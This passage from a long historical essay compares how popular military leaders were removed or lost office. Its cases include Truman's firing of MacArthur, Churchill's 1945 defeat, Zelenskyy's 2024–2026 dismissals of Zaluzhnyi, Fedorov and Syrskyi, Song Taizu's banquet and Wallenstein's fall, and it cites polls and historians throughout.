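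The Joint Chiefs met on Sunday, 8 April, and then went to Marshall's office, where he asked each for an opinion. All thought that, from a military point of view, MacArthur should be removed. Summarizing their reasons later, Bradley conceded that there was little evidence that MacArthur had ever disobeyed a direct order from the chiefs. But he said they no longer trusted MacArthur, and that a superior who has lost confidence in an important commander must replace him whether or not the facts justify it. They were also concerned that if MacArthur stayed, many Americans would conclude that civilians no longer controlled the military. Bradley reported their view on Monday morning, Marshall agreed, and Truman announced his decision.

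### Did atomic weapons affect the timing?

Some historians link MacArthur's removal to the deployment of nuclear weapons. On 6 April, the day he first consulted his advisers about MacArthur, Truman also agreed to give the Air Force custody of nine nuclear cores for bombers bound for the Pacific. He may have wanted a more reliable commander in place before the weapons arrived. Or he may have used the transfer to win the support of the Joint Chiefs for the removal, since they were alarmed by warnings of a large Soviet intervention.

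The chiefs worried about what MacArthur might start. An instruction quoted by the Truman Library Institute shows that they had told him the previous October to get Washington's authorisation before any action against targets in Chinese territory. On 5 April they approved a draft order that would let the Far East commander attack air bases in Manchuria if the enemy launched a major air attack on his forces. They would normally have sent him the order so that he could plan for it, but they kept its existence secret from him in case he made what Bradley called "a premature decision in carrying it out". Bradley later cited this problem among the reasons for the dismissal.

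The evidence that the bombs set the date is only circumstantial, though. Truman did not mention them in his diary entries for 6 and 7 April. MacArthur might not have controlled them, because when Washington sent atomic-capable bombers to the Pacific in July 1950 it did not give him operational control. He had also been more cautious about atomic weapons that winter than his reputation suggests, and in January he refused to consider a proposal to move some forward to cover a retreat. Martin chose to read out the letter on 5 April. Fear of escalation probably made the chiefs readier to see MacArthur go, but the letter is enough to explain why the crisis came that week.

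### Why the order worked at once

Truman meant to be considerate and have MacArthur told of his removal in person. Frank Pace, the secretary of the army, was visiting Korea and was supposed to fly to Tokyo and tell MacArthur at his home. But a power unit failed in Pusan and the instructions never reached Pace. Then, on the evening of 10 April, the White House heard that the *Chicago Tribune* had the story, so Truman sent the order over Army wires and had his press secretary call reporters in at one in the morning.

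News of MacArthur's dismissal reached Tokyo by radio before the official notice did. One of his aides heard the broadcast and told Mrs MacArthur, who told her husband during a lunch with guests. In the version that Walker repeats, he said, "Jeannie, we're going home at last." He immediately had General Hickey, a subordinate in Tokyo, telephone Ridgway, and he left Hickey in charge until Ridgway could fly over from the front. MacArthur later complained that nobody would have dismissed an office boy with so little regard for ordinary decencies. His staff were shocked and angry. They had known that relations with Truman were bad, but had expected a reprimand at most because they did not think anyone would dare do more.

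MacArthur was in a poor position to resist, had he wanted to. Most of his admirers were in the United States, where he commanded nobody and had not set foot since 1937. The troops doing the fighting were across the sea from him in Korea, under Ridgway's day-to-day command. The government had to send a general through a snowstorm to separate McClellan from his army, but MacArthur already worked largely apart from his.

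The replacement was also much better. Ridgway knew the war, had just turned it around, and needed no persuading to take command. Marshall and Bradley had lined up General James Van Fleet to take over the Eighth Army from him, so the change left no gap in command at the front. The order went out over Bradley's signature. An officer who wanted to help MacArthur defy it would have had to defy the president, Marshall and the head of every service while a Chinese army was a few miles away.

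MacArthur also left on comfortable terms. Truman's order (Truman Library, 1951) let him travel wherever he chose, and the accompanying statement called him "one of our greatest commanders". He kept his rank and faced no charges.

There is no sign that any officer thought of disobeying, and American soldiers were very probably loyal to the office rather than the man. But for the second time, that loyalty was not tested, because a popular general accepted his removal. MacArthur obeyed the order and told the Senate a few weeks later that he did not question the president's right to remove him.

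### The public reaction

The resistance to MacArthur's removal came from civilians. American Heritage's *Truman Vs. MacArthur* describes crowds hanging Truman in effigy, flags flying upside down and 125,000 telegrams reaching Washington within two days. The White House admitted its mail was running 20 to 1 against the president. Only four senators defended him on the day of the dismissal. Republican leaders demanded an investigation and got MacArthur an invitation to address Congress. He spoke on 19 April to a radio audience of some 30 million. One senator privately told a reporter he had feared that a crowd would march on the White House if MacArthur had kept talking. The next day New York held a parade for MacArthur. American Heritage puts the crowd at six million, which is surely too high, since it equals about three-quarters of the city's population.

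The polls are a better guide than the telegrams, because angry people write more telegrams than contented ones. Swift's *Americans Divided on Truman Firing MacArthur* gives the results of a Gallup survey that ran from 16 to 21 April, during MacArthur's return. Gallup asked the general public and a sample of people listed in *Who's Who in America*, a directory of prominent professionals and business leaders, the same question.

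| Truman's removal of MacArthur | General public | "Who's Who" sample |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 25% | 51% |
| Disapprove | 66% | 46% |
| No opinion | 9% | 3% |

The public disapproved of the removal by well over two to one, though by far less than 20 to 1. Prominent people were split almost evenly. Truman therefore did not have a broadly united elite behind him, but he did have the support of the small group whose cooperation he needed.

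Truman's approval rating was already below 30 percent before he dismissed MacArthur. Ten months after the dismissal, in February 1952, it fell to 22 percent, the lowest that Gallup had recorded for any president. The historian H. W. Brands, whom Klein interviewed, attributes this low to the dismissal, which he calls "political suicide", but the earlier ratings and the ten-month gap make it hard to be so sure.

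Truman's popularity was also suffering for other reasons. American forces had suffered 60,000 casualties by mid-April 1951, and no truce was in sight. Truman had also changed the war's purpose without explaining why. In the autumn of 1950 he had set out to free North Korea from communism, but after the Chinese attack he settled for restoring the old border. Many voters believed that communists had infiltrated the government, and Truman had encouraged such fears by describing every Soviet move as part of a plot to conquer the world. Corruption scandals hurt him as well. Firing MacArthur no doubt did further damage, but Truman was already very unpopular and so had less to lose than a popular president.

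### The Senate hearings

The Senate Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees began joint hearings on 3 May. Republicans had wanted them televised, but the Democrats, unsure what the generals would say, got them closed to the press and public. An admiral cut secrets from the transcripts before they were released.

MacArthur testified first, for three days and without notes. His most damaging claim was that his views were "practically identical" to those of the Joint Chiefs. If that was true, a civilian president had overruled the whole military to avoid winning. MacArthur could point to a memorandum of 12 January in which the chiefs tentatively agreed to several of the measures he was recommending against China.

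Marshall and the chiefs then spent 19 days contradicting MacArthur. Marshall said that nobody had vetoed the chiefs' memorandum. They had written it when they feared having to evacuate Korea, and that danger had passed within weeks. He called the quarrel a natural difference between a commander responsible for one area and leaders responsible for the security of the whole country, but said that MacArthur had come to disagree with policy too strongly to be trusted with a theatre commander's discretion. Bradley said that MacArthur's strategy would mean fighting "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time", and against the wrong enemy. General Collins of the Army complained that MacArthur had changed an approved plan in October without asking, and Admiral Sherman of the Navy that he tended to debate directives. General Vandenberg of the Air Force said that he had only a "shoestring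 air force" to meet commitments around the world.

The Joint Chiefs were more specific in the testimony that the censor removed, which stayed secret until the 1970s. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*, Brands quotes Bradley telling the senators that the Soviet Union had 35 divisions and about 85 submarines in the Far East. If it attacked, Bradley said, the United States might have difficulty even evacuating its troops from Korea. Vandenberg said that Korea was already absorbing 80 to 85 percent of the Air Force's tactical capacity, and that four times as many air groups would be "a drop in the bucket" over China. The chiefs rejected MacArthur's complaint that he was fighting with one hand tied while China fought all out. The Chinese had not bombed American ports, supply lines or bases in Japan, and Bradley told the senators,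 "We are fighting under rather favorable rules for ourselves."

Brands believes this secret evidence quietly turned leading Republicans against MacArthur. It may have, but he also says they never explained themselves, so the claim is hard to check. Eight of the 26 senators heard all of it and still issued a report that praised MacArthur and criticised the administration. The committees as a whole published no findings.

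The public testimony had a clearer effect. James Reston of the *New York Times* wrote that MacArthur had "started as the prosecutor and is now the defendant". MacArthur had rested his case on the authority of professional soldiers, so only they could refute it. Truman had tried in two radio addresses and persuaded few people. Republicans could call Truman a failed shopkeeper, but most did not want to attack Bradley, a hero of the Second World War with no political history, in the middle of another war. After Bradley testified, Republicans tried to stop the committees from calling the other chiefs, and narrowly lost the vote.

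The chiefs did not make Truman's policy popular. In a late May Gallup poll about the dispute over the war, 19 percent of respondents supported Truman's position, 30 percent supported MacArthur's, and half were undecided. Gallup's April poll had asked about the dismissal instead, so the two polls don't measure a change of opinion. They do suggest that many people who disliked the dismissal were not committed to MacArthur's strategy. Survey experiments have since tested deference to military opinion more directly.

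The chiefs were defending a decision they had endorsed, and American Heritage calls their testimony "often glib and evasive". They played down how close they had come to MacArthur's programme in January. Time magazine, which described them as "four minds speaking as one", noted that they thought the country might still have to try his plan some day. They also agreed that the government had bungled the dismissal. But they were united on the main points, and MacArthur's supporters could not quote any of them as a rival military authority.

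### MacArthur and the 1952 nomination

By the end of June, armistice talks were expected and public interest in the dismissal had faded. MacArthur had meanwhile started a speaking tour in Texas, where he appeared in uniform, accused the administration of moral weakness and warned of "insidious forces working from within". He denied having presidential ambitions, but hardly anybody believed him. According to American Heritage, the tour did him more harm than anything his opponents had done, because he now sounded like a man running for office.

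MacArthur still had a chance to revive his prospects in July 1952, when he gave the keynote speech at the Republican convention. It went badly, and before he finished, the delegates' chatter had almost drowned him out. Only a handful of them voted for him. The party nominated Dwight Eisenhower, also a victorious general, so Republicans did not object to having one as president. Brands suggests that MacArthur had misread the crowds of 1951, who were thanking him for World War II. He had received no victory parade in 1945 because he had stayed in Japan.

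### Strong institutions or a stubborn president?

People often cite the case as proof that American institutions can remove any general, however popular, and the handover of command supports that view. Truman, whom most of the country disliked, sent a short message dismissing MacArthur, the country's most admired soldier, and MacArthur obeyed it the same afternoon. Congress held hearings that gave MacArthur's supporters an outlet for their anger, and the Joint Chiefs' history quotes an observer who called the hearings a "safety valve".

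Institutions look weaker in the months before MacArthur's removal. Truman could legally have removed him in August 1950 but did not do so until April 1951. The chiefs were all much junior to MacArthur and rarely gave him a firm order. In December 1950 Ridgway asked Vandenberg why the chiefs did not just tell MacArthur what to do, and Vandenberg replied, "What good would that do?" In April the chiefs were hiding an important order from MacArthur and had still not asked the president to replace him. A more cautious president could have kept sending reminders until the war ended.

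So the decision depended on Truman, but the institutions did more than he did to make it easy to carry out. Even his courage depended partly on them, since he waited until his senior soldiers had agreed and could share the blame. Marshall received much of that blame, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Marshall and the Relief of MacArthur* (2018). The weakness of this arrangement was that civilian control depended on military opinion. If Bradley or even one of the service chiefs had sided with MacArthur at the hearings, Truman would have kept his legal authority, but he would have found the removal much harder to defend.

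## Popular war leaders facing voters and crowds: Britain in 1945, Ukraine in 2024 and 2026

MacArthur's admirers could protest and send telegrams, but they could not vote on his dismissal. British voters removed Winston Churchill from office in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Ukrainians have had no national election since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, because martial law forbids one. When President Volodymyr Zelenskyy removed his commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, in February 2024 and his defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in July 2026, people who objected could only tell pollsters or protest in the street. Most of the public admired Churchill and Zaluzhnyi when they lost their posts, but much of Fedorov's support appeared only after his dismissal.

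Churchill was a head of government who resigned after his party lost an election, rather than being dismissed. We therefore can't learn from his case whether a government could have taken command away from a victor the public loved. But the election is a rare measure of how much a victor's popularity helps him when the public can act on it.

### Churchill's approval and Labour's lead

Churchill became prime minister in May 1940 at the head of a coalition that included his Conservatives and the Labour Party. The historian Vernon Bogdanor (2014) reports in *The General Election, 1945* that Churchill's support in wartime opinion polls never fell below 78 percent and was usually well over 80. But when Gallup resumed asking about the parties in June 1943, it found Labour on 38 percent and the Conservatives on 31. By February 1945 Labour was 20 points ahead.

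These results are compatible, because approving of Churchill did not mean wanting a Conservative government. Even if every Conservative supporter approved of him in June 1943, they made up at most about 40 percent of those who approved. The rest backed Labour or another party, or were undecided. They could consistently approve of him, since his government included many Labour ministers.

By-election results followed the same pattern. The main parties had agreed not to fight each other for seats during the war, but the Conservatives still lost eleven, to left-wing independents and a small new party called Common Wealth. Some Conservatives tried to turn these contests into tests of patriotism. Their candidate at Daventry said that Germany, Italy and Japan would be pleased if he lost.

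Hardly anyone concluded from the polls that Churchill would lose. Gallup had been polling in Britain only since 1937, and politicians trusted their instincts more. Hugh Dalton, a Labour minister, said in 1943 that it would be "total lunacy" for his party to fight Churchill. On election day the *News Chronicle* published a Gallup poll that was almost exactly right, but almost everyone ignored it. The *Daily Express* said the same day that there were reasons to expect Churchill's return. Experienced politicians had seen crowds cheering Churchill and assumed that those people would vote for him.

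### How the coalition ended

Churchill would have preferred not to run against Labour. In a broadcast in March 1943 he invited the party to keep the coalition going after the war, and several of its leading ministers liked the idea, but the members refused. In May 1945 he asked to extend the coalition only until the defeat of Japan, which people expected to take another eighteen months. The government had promised an election as soon as the war in Europe ended, so he suggested a referendum to approve the delay.

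Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and deputy prime minister, was willing to accept the plan. He and his colleagues asked only for an extra sentence promising work on social security and full employment, and Churchill agreed. Labour's National Executive then rejected the plan with three dissenters, and the party conference rejected it almost unanimously. Attlee wrote to Churchill turning down the offer, which Attlee had helped draft, and called the referendum a weapon of dictators. Bogdanor points out that Labour had also put Churchill in Downing Street, by refusing to serve under Neville Chamberlain in 1940.

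The members' decision may have mattered more than anything in the campaign. In 1918 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, fought an election in alliance with the Conservatives and won it as the man who had won the First World War. Credit for a victory can therefore win an election, at least when much of the possible opposition is on the victor's side. With Labour out of the coalition, Churchill had to run as the leader of one party against another, and could no longer present himself as the only choice for voters who were glad to have won the war.

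### The result, and the soldiers' votes

Britain voted on 5 July, and officials waited three weeks to count so that ballots from servicemen overseas could arrive. During the wait, Churchill went to the Potsdam conference with Truman and Stalin, then flew home for the result. Bishop (2020), in *A Blessing Effectively Disguised*, writes that Churchill's doctor left most of his luggage in Germany because he expected to be back soon. Labour won 393 seats to the Conservatives' 213, and Attlee went back to Potsdam in Churchill's place.

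The average swing to Labour, roughly the net share of voters who moved from the Conservatives, was 12 or 13 percent. It was only about 2 percent in Glasgow but around 23 percent in the suburbs of London and Birmingham. Labour already held many working-class seats, so much of its new majority came from middle-class suburbs. Bogdanor thinks most people who voted Labour wanted limited social reform and were to the right of the government they elected. If so, many of them had probably not disliked Churchill all along.

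The forces voted heavily for Labour, which Bishop contrasts with the soldiers' vote for Lincoln over McClellan in 1864. There is little evidence, though, that Churchill's army had turned against him. Servicemen were young, and younger voters leaned towards Labour anyway. Only about two-thirds of those eligible had registered, and turnout among soldiers was 59 percent, which implies that about four in ten of the eligible men voted. Some Conservatives complained that the army's current affairs lectures had indoctrinated the troops. The Conversation's *How Winston Churchill lost the 1945 election* calls this complaint "pretty flimsy stuff". Bogdanor agrees that the lectures tended to lean left, but does not think the service vote decided the election.

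### Gratitude and a mandate

Voters may be grateful to a leader for what he has done but give someone else the mandate for the next job because they think that person would do it better. Attlee drew this distinction in a campaign broadcast the day after Churchill claimed that a socialist government would have to fall back on "some form of Gestapo". Attlee said that Churchill evidently wanted to show people how different the leader of a united nation was from the leader of the Conservative Party. He said Churchill must have feared that those who had followed him in war might be tempted to follow him further "out of gratitude", and thanked him for curing them of that temptation.

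Historians disagree about how much damage the Gestapo speech did. The Conversation treats it as a major miscalculation, and it was a strange thing to say about men Churchill had just offered to keep governing with. Bogdanor calls its influence a myth. According to the polls, 84 percent of voters had made up their minds before the campaign started, and the Conservatives gained ground between February and July. This evidence makes Bogdanor's view the stronger one, though it does not rule out that the Conservatives would have gained more without the speech.

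Labour's best asset was its record in office. Its leaders had been governing for five years, so voters had less reason to worry, as they often do about an opposition party, that it wouldn't know how to govern. Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had mostly run the war, while Labour ministers ran much of what civilians saw every day. Ernest Bevin directed the country's labour force, Herbert Morrison was home secretary and Dalton ran the Board of Trade. Churchill's daughter Sarah wrote to him that socialism "as practised in the War" had done nobody any harm and many people good, and that children had never been so well fed.

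Attlee himself made much less of an impression on the public. When pollsters asked in 1942 who should succeed Churchill, 2 percent named Attlee. Shortly before the campaign, Harold Laski, the chairman of Labour's National Executive, asked him to resign for the good of the party and reminded him that Churchill had changed generals before El Alamein. Attlee thanked Laski for his letter, "the contents of which have been noted", and stayed. The public could give up Churchill without a second hero to replace him because the war had given it a group of people it trusted to run the country.

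Voters also had a clear idea of what they wanted next. In December 1942 the economist William Beveridge had published a plan for a much larger welfare state, and the coalition praised it but would not promise to pay for it. This reminded people of the social reforms politicians had promised in 1918 and never delivered. According to The Conversation, Lloyd George's poor record after his victory had also convinced many people that a good war leader need not be good in peacetime. The Conservatives asked the country to let Churchill "finish the job", while Labour's slogan was "Let us face the future".

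Many voters blamed the Conservatives for the unemployment of the 1930s and for appeasing Hitler. Harold Macmillan, a future Conservative prime minister, said that people had voted against the ghost of Chamberlain, not against Churchill. That is mostly convincing, but it may be too kind to Churchill. Labour and the Liberals agreed not to oppose him in his own constituency, Woodford, yet an unknown independent got more than 10,000 votes there. Bogdanor, though, thinks the Conservatives might have lost even more heavily without him. Churchill's popularity probably helped his party, but the party had started too far behind to win.

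Churchill resigned on the day of the count. When the king offered him the Order of the Garter, he declined, saying that the voters had just given him the order of the boot. He told an aide that people were entitled to vote as they pleased, and that this was what they had been fighting for. Defeat was easier to accept because he lost only his office. He remained leader of his party, lost again in 1950 and returned as prime minister in 1951, when the Conservatives won more seats than Labour but fewer votes. It also helped that nobody expected an invasion of Britain any longer, although the country was still at war with Japan.

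### Zaluzhnyi goes to London

Zaluzhnyi was in command when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Ukrainians gave him much of the credit for saving Kyiv. Two years later, after a failed counteroffensive, Zelenskyy replaced him with Oleksandr Syrskyi, the head of the ground forces, and then made Zaluzhnyi ambassador to the United Kingdom. This was a classic way to sideline a general, and Zaluzhnyi accepted it.

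24 Канал's *Зеленский, Залужный или Буданов* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people by the polling company Rating in late November 2026. Zaluzhnyi was the most trusted person in the survey, with 65 percent to Zelenskyy's 59. But when Rating asked whom people would support in the first round of a presidential election, 31 percent chose Zelenskyy and 18.6 percent chose Zaluzhnyi.

So for every ten people who trusted the general, fewer than three would vote for him. Some of that gap arises because a respondent can trust several people but vote for only one, and Rating offered a long list. The gap still resembles the one between Churchill's approval and his party's support. Many Ukrainians evidently think well of Zaluzhnyi without preferring him to their current president.

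### The dismissal of Fedorov

Fedorov was a 35-year-old civilian who commanded no troops and had been defence minister for only six months when Zelenskyy dismissed him. Many people praised him for his technological reforms, for tackling corruption in the defence sector and for Ukraine's recent successes in the war (*Ukrainians back ousted defence minister as political crisis brews*, Reuters report in Dunya News, 2026). Hájek (2026), in *Zelenskyj má problém, Fedorov ho drví v prieskumoch*, attributes his appeal to a modern image and to his promise that the mass use of drones would end conscription. Because Ukraine had not won, Fedorov did not have full credit for victory, but he did have credit for a way of fighting that people hoped would win.

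That way of fighting brought him into conflict with Syrskyi. ABC News' *How protests over a popular minister's firing sparked Ukraine's sudden military reset* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes months of increasingly bitter disagreement between the two. Fedorov wanted a war run on data and new technology, while Syrskyi stuck to a more traditional doctrine based on ground forces. A Western defence official said they were on "different planets".

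Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov after a meeting with military leaders, in a wider reshuffle that also pushed out the prime minister, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle*. Thomas (2026) reported the dismissal on 15 July in *Ukraine's Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov dismissed*. Fedorov did not leave as quietly as Zaluzhnyi had. On 16 July he accused Syrskyi of blocking reforms and of thinking about how to split the country instead of how to defeat Russia, according to *Dismissed Defense Minister Fedorov Accuses Syrsky of Blocking Reforms and Dividing Ukraine* (Kostezh and Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

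Fedorov also turned down a job as an adviser. He said the people already protesting were defending the reforms, not him (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Fedorov Turns Down Zelensky's Offer*). Syrskyi appealed for unity, while Zelenskyy defended the reshuffle and indicated that he still wanted Ihor Klymenko, a former police chief, to run the ministry (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Syrsky Breaks Silence After Fedorov's Attack*).

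Over the following days, thousands of people demonstrated to demand Fedorov's return and Syrskyi's removal. Some accused Syrskyi of disregarding soldiers' lives, and his association with an assault regiment known as Skelia made the accusation more damaging. Journalists had reported allegations of torture in its training camps and dozens of deaths outside combat. Fedorov's dismissal gave people an occasion to protest about all of this, which helps explain why the dispute over it turned so quickly into a campaign against Syrskyi.

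The pollster Rating surveyed Ukrainians on 20 and 21 July, and the Ukrainian site Texty published the results in *Більшість українців проти звільнення Федорова та підтримують відставку Сирського* (2026). Seventy-two percent opposed Fedorov's dismissal and 5 percent supported it, a wider margin than Gallup found on MacArthur's dismissal in 1951. By contrast, 55 percent supported dismissing Syrskyi and 15 percent opposed it.

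### Syrskyi falls instead

Zelenskyy dismissed Syrskyi on 21 July. The Associated Press thought he was trying to contain the political damage. He had backed down before, in 2025, when protests helped persuade him to restore the independence of Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies after he moved to curb their powers.

The new commander-in-chief was Mykhailo Drapatyi, a battlefield general whom troops and fellow officers respected. He belonged to a younger generation than Syrskyi and had taken up many of the reforms that Fedorov's supporters wanted. The next day he posed for a photograph with Zelenskyy, Syrskyi and Yevhenii Khmara, the acting defence minister. Syrskyi had led the whole army, yet he lost his command within a week of the first protests. There is no sign that any unit refused orders on his behalf or Fedorov's.

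Zelenskyy did not meet the protesters' other demand, to reinstate Fedorov. He had justified the dismissal by saying that Fedorov's conflict with Syrskyi was beyond repair, but that reason no longer applied once Syrskyi had gone too. Zelenskyy may have had other reasons, or thought that reinstating a minister because a crowd demanded it would weaken his authority too much. He offered Fedorov several other posts, including deputy prime minister for defence innovation. Fedorov replied that none of them carried enough power to continue the reforms. He would accept only the post of defence minister, according to CNA's *Ukraine's ousted defence minister pushes for return* (2026).

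On 24 July protesters announced an open-ended rally, but only hundreds came to the presidential office that day, compared with thousands on the streets the week before. Dmytro Koziatynskyi, a veteran and one of the organisers, said they did not need Fedorov "just as a figurehead". Zelenskyy had still not sent parliament a permanent candidate for the ministry. Khmara came from the domestic security service, where he had commanded special forces and overseen long-range operations (Orlova, 2026, *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine's Defense Ministry*). One protester complained that the country could not spare six months for a new minister to settle in, but still called Khmara effective.

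The crisis was still going on in early August, according to Euronews' *Zelenskyy's military shake‑up continues* (2026). *Fedorov decries corruption in Defense Ministry, doubles down on calls for elections* (Basmat, 2026) reports that on 22 August Fedorov alleged widespread corruption in his old ministry and repeated his call for Ukraine to prepare for elections even while the war continued. An offer of another post removes a rival from politics only if he takes it, and Fedorov would have found it awkward to make these statements as an adviser or a deputy prime minister.

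### What happened to Fedorov's support

Rating asked about several of the same politicians during the crisis and four months later.

| Rating's results | About a week earlier | 20–21 July | 25–26 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Fedorov | 35% | 65% | 31% |
| Trust Syrskyi | 39% | 23% | – |
| Trust Zaluzhnyi | – | 70% | 65% |
| Trust Zelenskyy | – | 59% | 59% |
| Would vote for Fedorov | – | 13.4% | 3.1% |
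| Would vote for Zaluzhnyi | – | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| Would vote for Zelenskyy | – | 22.3% | 31% |

Journalists called Fedorov a popular minister, but only about a third of Ukrainians said they trusted him at the start of the crisis. His rating then almost doubled in a week. Zelenskyy had in effect made him a national hero by dismissing him. A leader who checks a subordinate's popularity before removing him may therefore underestimate the support he will have afterwards, because some of it appears only in response to the removal.

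Other polls confirm the surge. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) found that 63 percent of respondents trusted Fedorov in the second half of July, according to LB.ua's *Українці найбільше довіряють Залужному Федорову і Буданову* (2026). In late August, an unpublished poll put him third in a presidential race with 16 percent, according to a report in The Economist cited in Meduza's *The Economist* (2026).

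By late November he was still out of the ministry and had lost most of this support. The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because 29 percent of Rating's respondents said they had never heard of him, which is hard to believe when 65 percent had trusted him in July. His trust rating and vote share both come from that survey, so a flaw in it would affect both. But a drop from 13 percent of the vote to 3 is too large for ordinary sampling error to explain.

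Zelenskyy fared better in the crisis. In a KIIS survey that ended on 3 August, 55 percent of Ukrainians trusted him and 40 percent did not, and KIIS's sociologists saw no collapse in trust after the protests, according to LB.ua's *після кадрових рішень і протестів обвалу довіри до Зеленського серед опитаних немає* (2026). In October his rating was 54 percent. Grushetskyi's *Dynamics of trust in President V. Zelenskyy* (2026) reports that trust was only 43 percent among people interviewed on the first two days of that survey, and 57 percent among those interviewed over the following week, after the United States had put new pressure on Ukraine.

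Grushetskyi thinks this was mostly a rally round the flag. He also warns that ratings tend to be a little lower in the first days of a survey, and the early group had only 274 people. Still, if he is right, outside danger can help either side in a removal. It protected McClellan in September 1862, when Lincoln had nobody else to turn to, and in Ukraine it seems to have helped the president who made the removal.

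### Why the protests did not bring him back

Public anger over Fedorov's dismissal caused Zelenskyy much more trouble than he can have expected. Demonstrations lasted for weeks and probably led to the departure of Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, though he had enough critics that he might have gone before long anyway. The protesters did not get Fedorov reinstated, because they could not appoint a minister themselves. They could only put pressure on Zelenskyy, and he made a different concession.

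Drapatyi was a clever choice for that purpose. Fedorov had insisted that the protests were about reform, and Koziatynskyi had said much the same. If they meant it, a respected general who favoured many of the same reforms gave them much of what they wanted. By August, 56 percent of Ukrainians trusted Drapatyi, according to ZN.ua's *Новому головкому довіряє більшість українців* (2026). A successor who keeps a leader's methods may satisfy people who admired the leader for those methods, but will not satisfy people devoted to the man himself.

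It is harder to explain why Zaluzhnyi kept his following and Fedorov did not. Zaluzhnyi's reputation rested on the defence of Ukraine in 2022, which millions had lived through, while Fedorov had been minister for half a year and owed much of his fame to a single week. Zaluzhnyi may also have benefited from staying out of the quarrel. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

An election would have let Fedorov's supporters overrule Zelenskyy, which the protests could not do. But Churchill's defeat shows that we can't assume they would have. Rating's July survey was taken when Fedorov was at his most popular and almost three-quarters of the country opposed his dismissal, yet more people would still have voted for Zelenskyy than for him.

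## Removals by rulers who did not face voters

A ruler who doesn't face elections has to worry mainly about the army when removing a commander, rather than about crowds and polls, as Zelenskyy did when he dismissed Fedorov. Taizu, the first emperor of China's Song dynasty, paid his generals to leave. Ferdinand II, the Holy Roman Emperor, had his best-known general killed. The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin sent Marshal Georgy Zhukov to a provincial command. Nikita Khrushchev later lined up other senior officers against Zhukov while Zhukov was abroad, then dismissed him. President Mahinda Rajapaksa of Sri Lanka was elected, but voters had no say when he took away General Sarath Fonseka's command by appointing him to a grander job without troops. Rajapaksa's government later imprisoned Fonseka.

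### Taizu's banquet

Taizu, born Zhao Kuangyin, took the throne in 960, when his soldiers draped an emperor's yellow robe over his shoulders. He had been a commander of the palace guard, so he knew that its commanders could seize power. According to 5000yan's *Remove Military Power with a Cup of Wine*, his adviser Zhao Pu told him that regional generals had been breaking away for generations because rulers were too weak and their ministers too strong. Taizu began by taking back military command.

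In the traditional story, which the magazine The World of Chinese retells, Emperor Taizu of Song invited several senior guard commanders to drink with him in 961. He sent the servants away and confessed that he could not sleep through a single night. When the generals asked why, he asked what they would do if their own subordinates, hoping for wealth and honour, draped the imperial yellow robe on them. The next day they all pleaded illness and resigned. The Hong Kong site Chiculture adds that he had urged them to live in comfort and marry their families into his.

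The offer was generous, but it came with a threat. Taizu had just told the generals that he considered them dangerous, and in Chiculture's version they resigned because they feared for their lives. The marriages made his promise easier to believe, because breaking it would have meant ruining his own in-laws. He seems to have kept his word. Shi Shouxin, one of the most senior guests, died a rich man more than twenty years later.

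There are good reasons to doubt that the banquet took place. The story comes from collections of anecdotes attributed to Ding Wei and Wang Zeng, officials born after 961. Modern retellings give different years, 962 in Chiculture and 963 in 5000yan. The usual date also falls just after the death of Taizu's mother, when the court was in mourning and a drinking party would have been scandalous. But the generals did leave the guard at about this time, so Taizu may still have bought them out. The buy-out required less cooperation than any other method, because Taizu dealt with the commanders directly and did not need to turn anyone against them.

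### Wallenstein's dismissal and recall

Ferdinand could hardly have bought out Albrecht von Wallenstein, because he owed Wallenstein money. Wallenstein came from a minor Bohemian noble family and had acquired about 2,000 square miles of land, much of it taken from defeated rebels. *I doe not find him, howsoever our great Enemy, to have deserved* (Pert, 2023) recounts that Wallenstein lent Ferdinand 1.6 million florins and then raised an army for him. By 1629 the army had 100,000 men on paper. Wallenstein supported it largely through "contributions", payments that his troops extracted from the districts where they were stationed. Ferdinand made him generalissimo and gave him the duchy of Mecklenburg.

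Ferdinand dismissed Wallenstein in August 1630. The emperor's Jesuit confessor and the electors, the princes who chose the emperors, had insisted on it. Wallenstein went home without resisting. But King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden had landed in northern Germany that summer, and he then won several decisive victories. In April 1632 Ferdinand gave Wallenstein his command back, with wider military and diplomatic powers than before.

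A ruler who recalls a general in an emergency has to accept the general's terms. Wallenstein had also learned that Ferdinand would drop him once the danger seemed to have passed. Historians disagree about how far this turned him against the emperor. *Wallenstein*, a short online biography, says that he considered changing sides before his recall and contacted the Swedes. Ward, in *Wallenstein and Bernard of Weimar*, thinks he probably had no definite intention of disloyalty until after the Battle of Lützen in November 1632, where Gustavus Adolphus died. But Ward describes a meeting in September 1633 at which the Saxon commander, Arnim, told the Swedish chancellor that Wallenstein would not submit to a second dismissal and would break with the emperor if Sweden supported him. The next month Wallenstein demanded that Arnim join him against the Swedes instead, so it is hard to know what he wanted.

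### How Ferdinand took away Wallenstein's army

By the end of 1633 Ferdinand was complaining that he seemed to have another sovereign at his side. Wallenstein had released an important prisoner, refused to mount a winter campaign to recover Regensburg, and quartered his troops on the emperor's own lands. Spain, Ferdinand's ally, threatened to stop its subsidies unless he removed the general. Three of Wallenstein's senior officers, Matthias Gallas, Ottavio Piccolomini and Johann von Aldringen, had tired of his inactivity in distant Silesia and had been conspiring against him since August.

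Wallenstein tried to make himself impossible to dismiss. In January 1634 he summoned about fifty commanders to his headquarters at Pilsen, in Bohemia, and had a deputy announce that he intended to resign. They begged him to stay, and at a drunken banquet they signed a promise of loyalty to him. According to the Spanish ambassador, Wallenstein personally struck out a clause that limited the promise to the time he remained in the emperor's service. The ambassador wanted Wallenstein removed, so he may have embellished the story. Some recent historians think Wallenstein was only seeking reassurance, or warning Ferdinand not to dismiss him. The court decided that it had to remove him.

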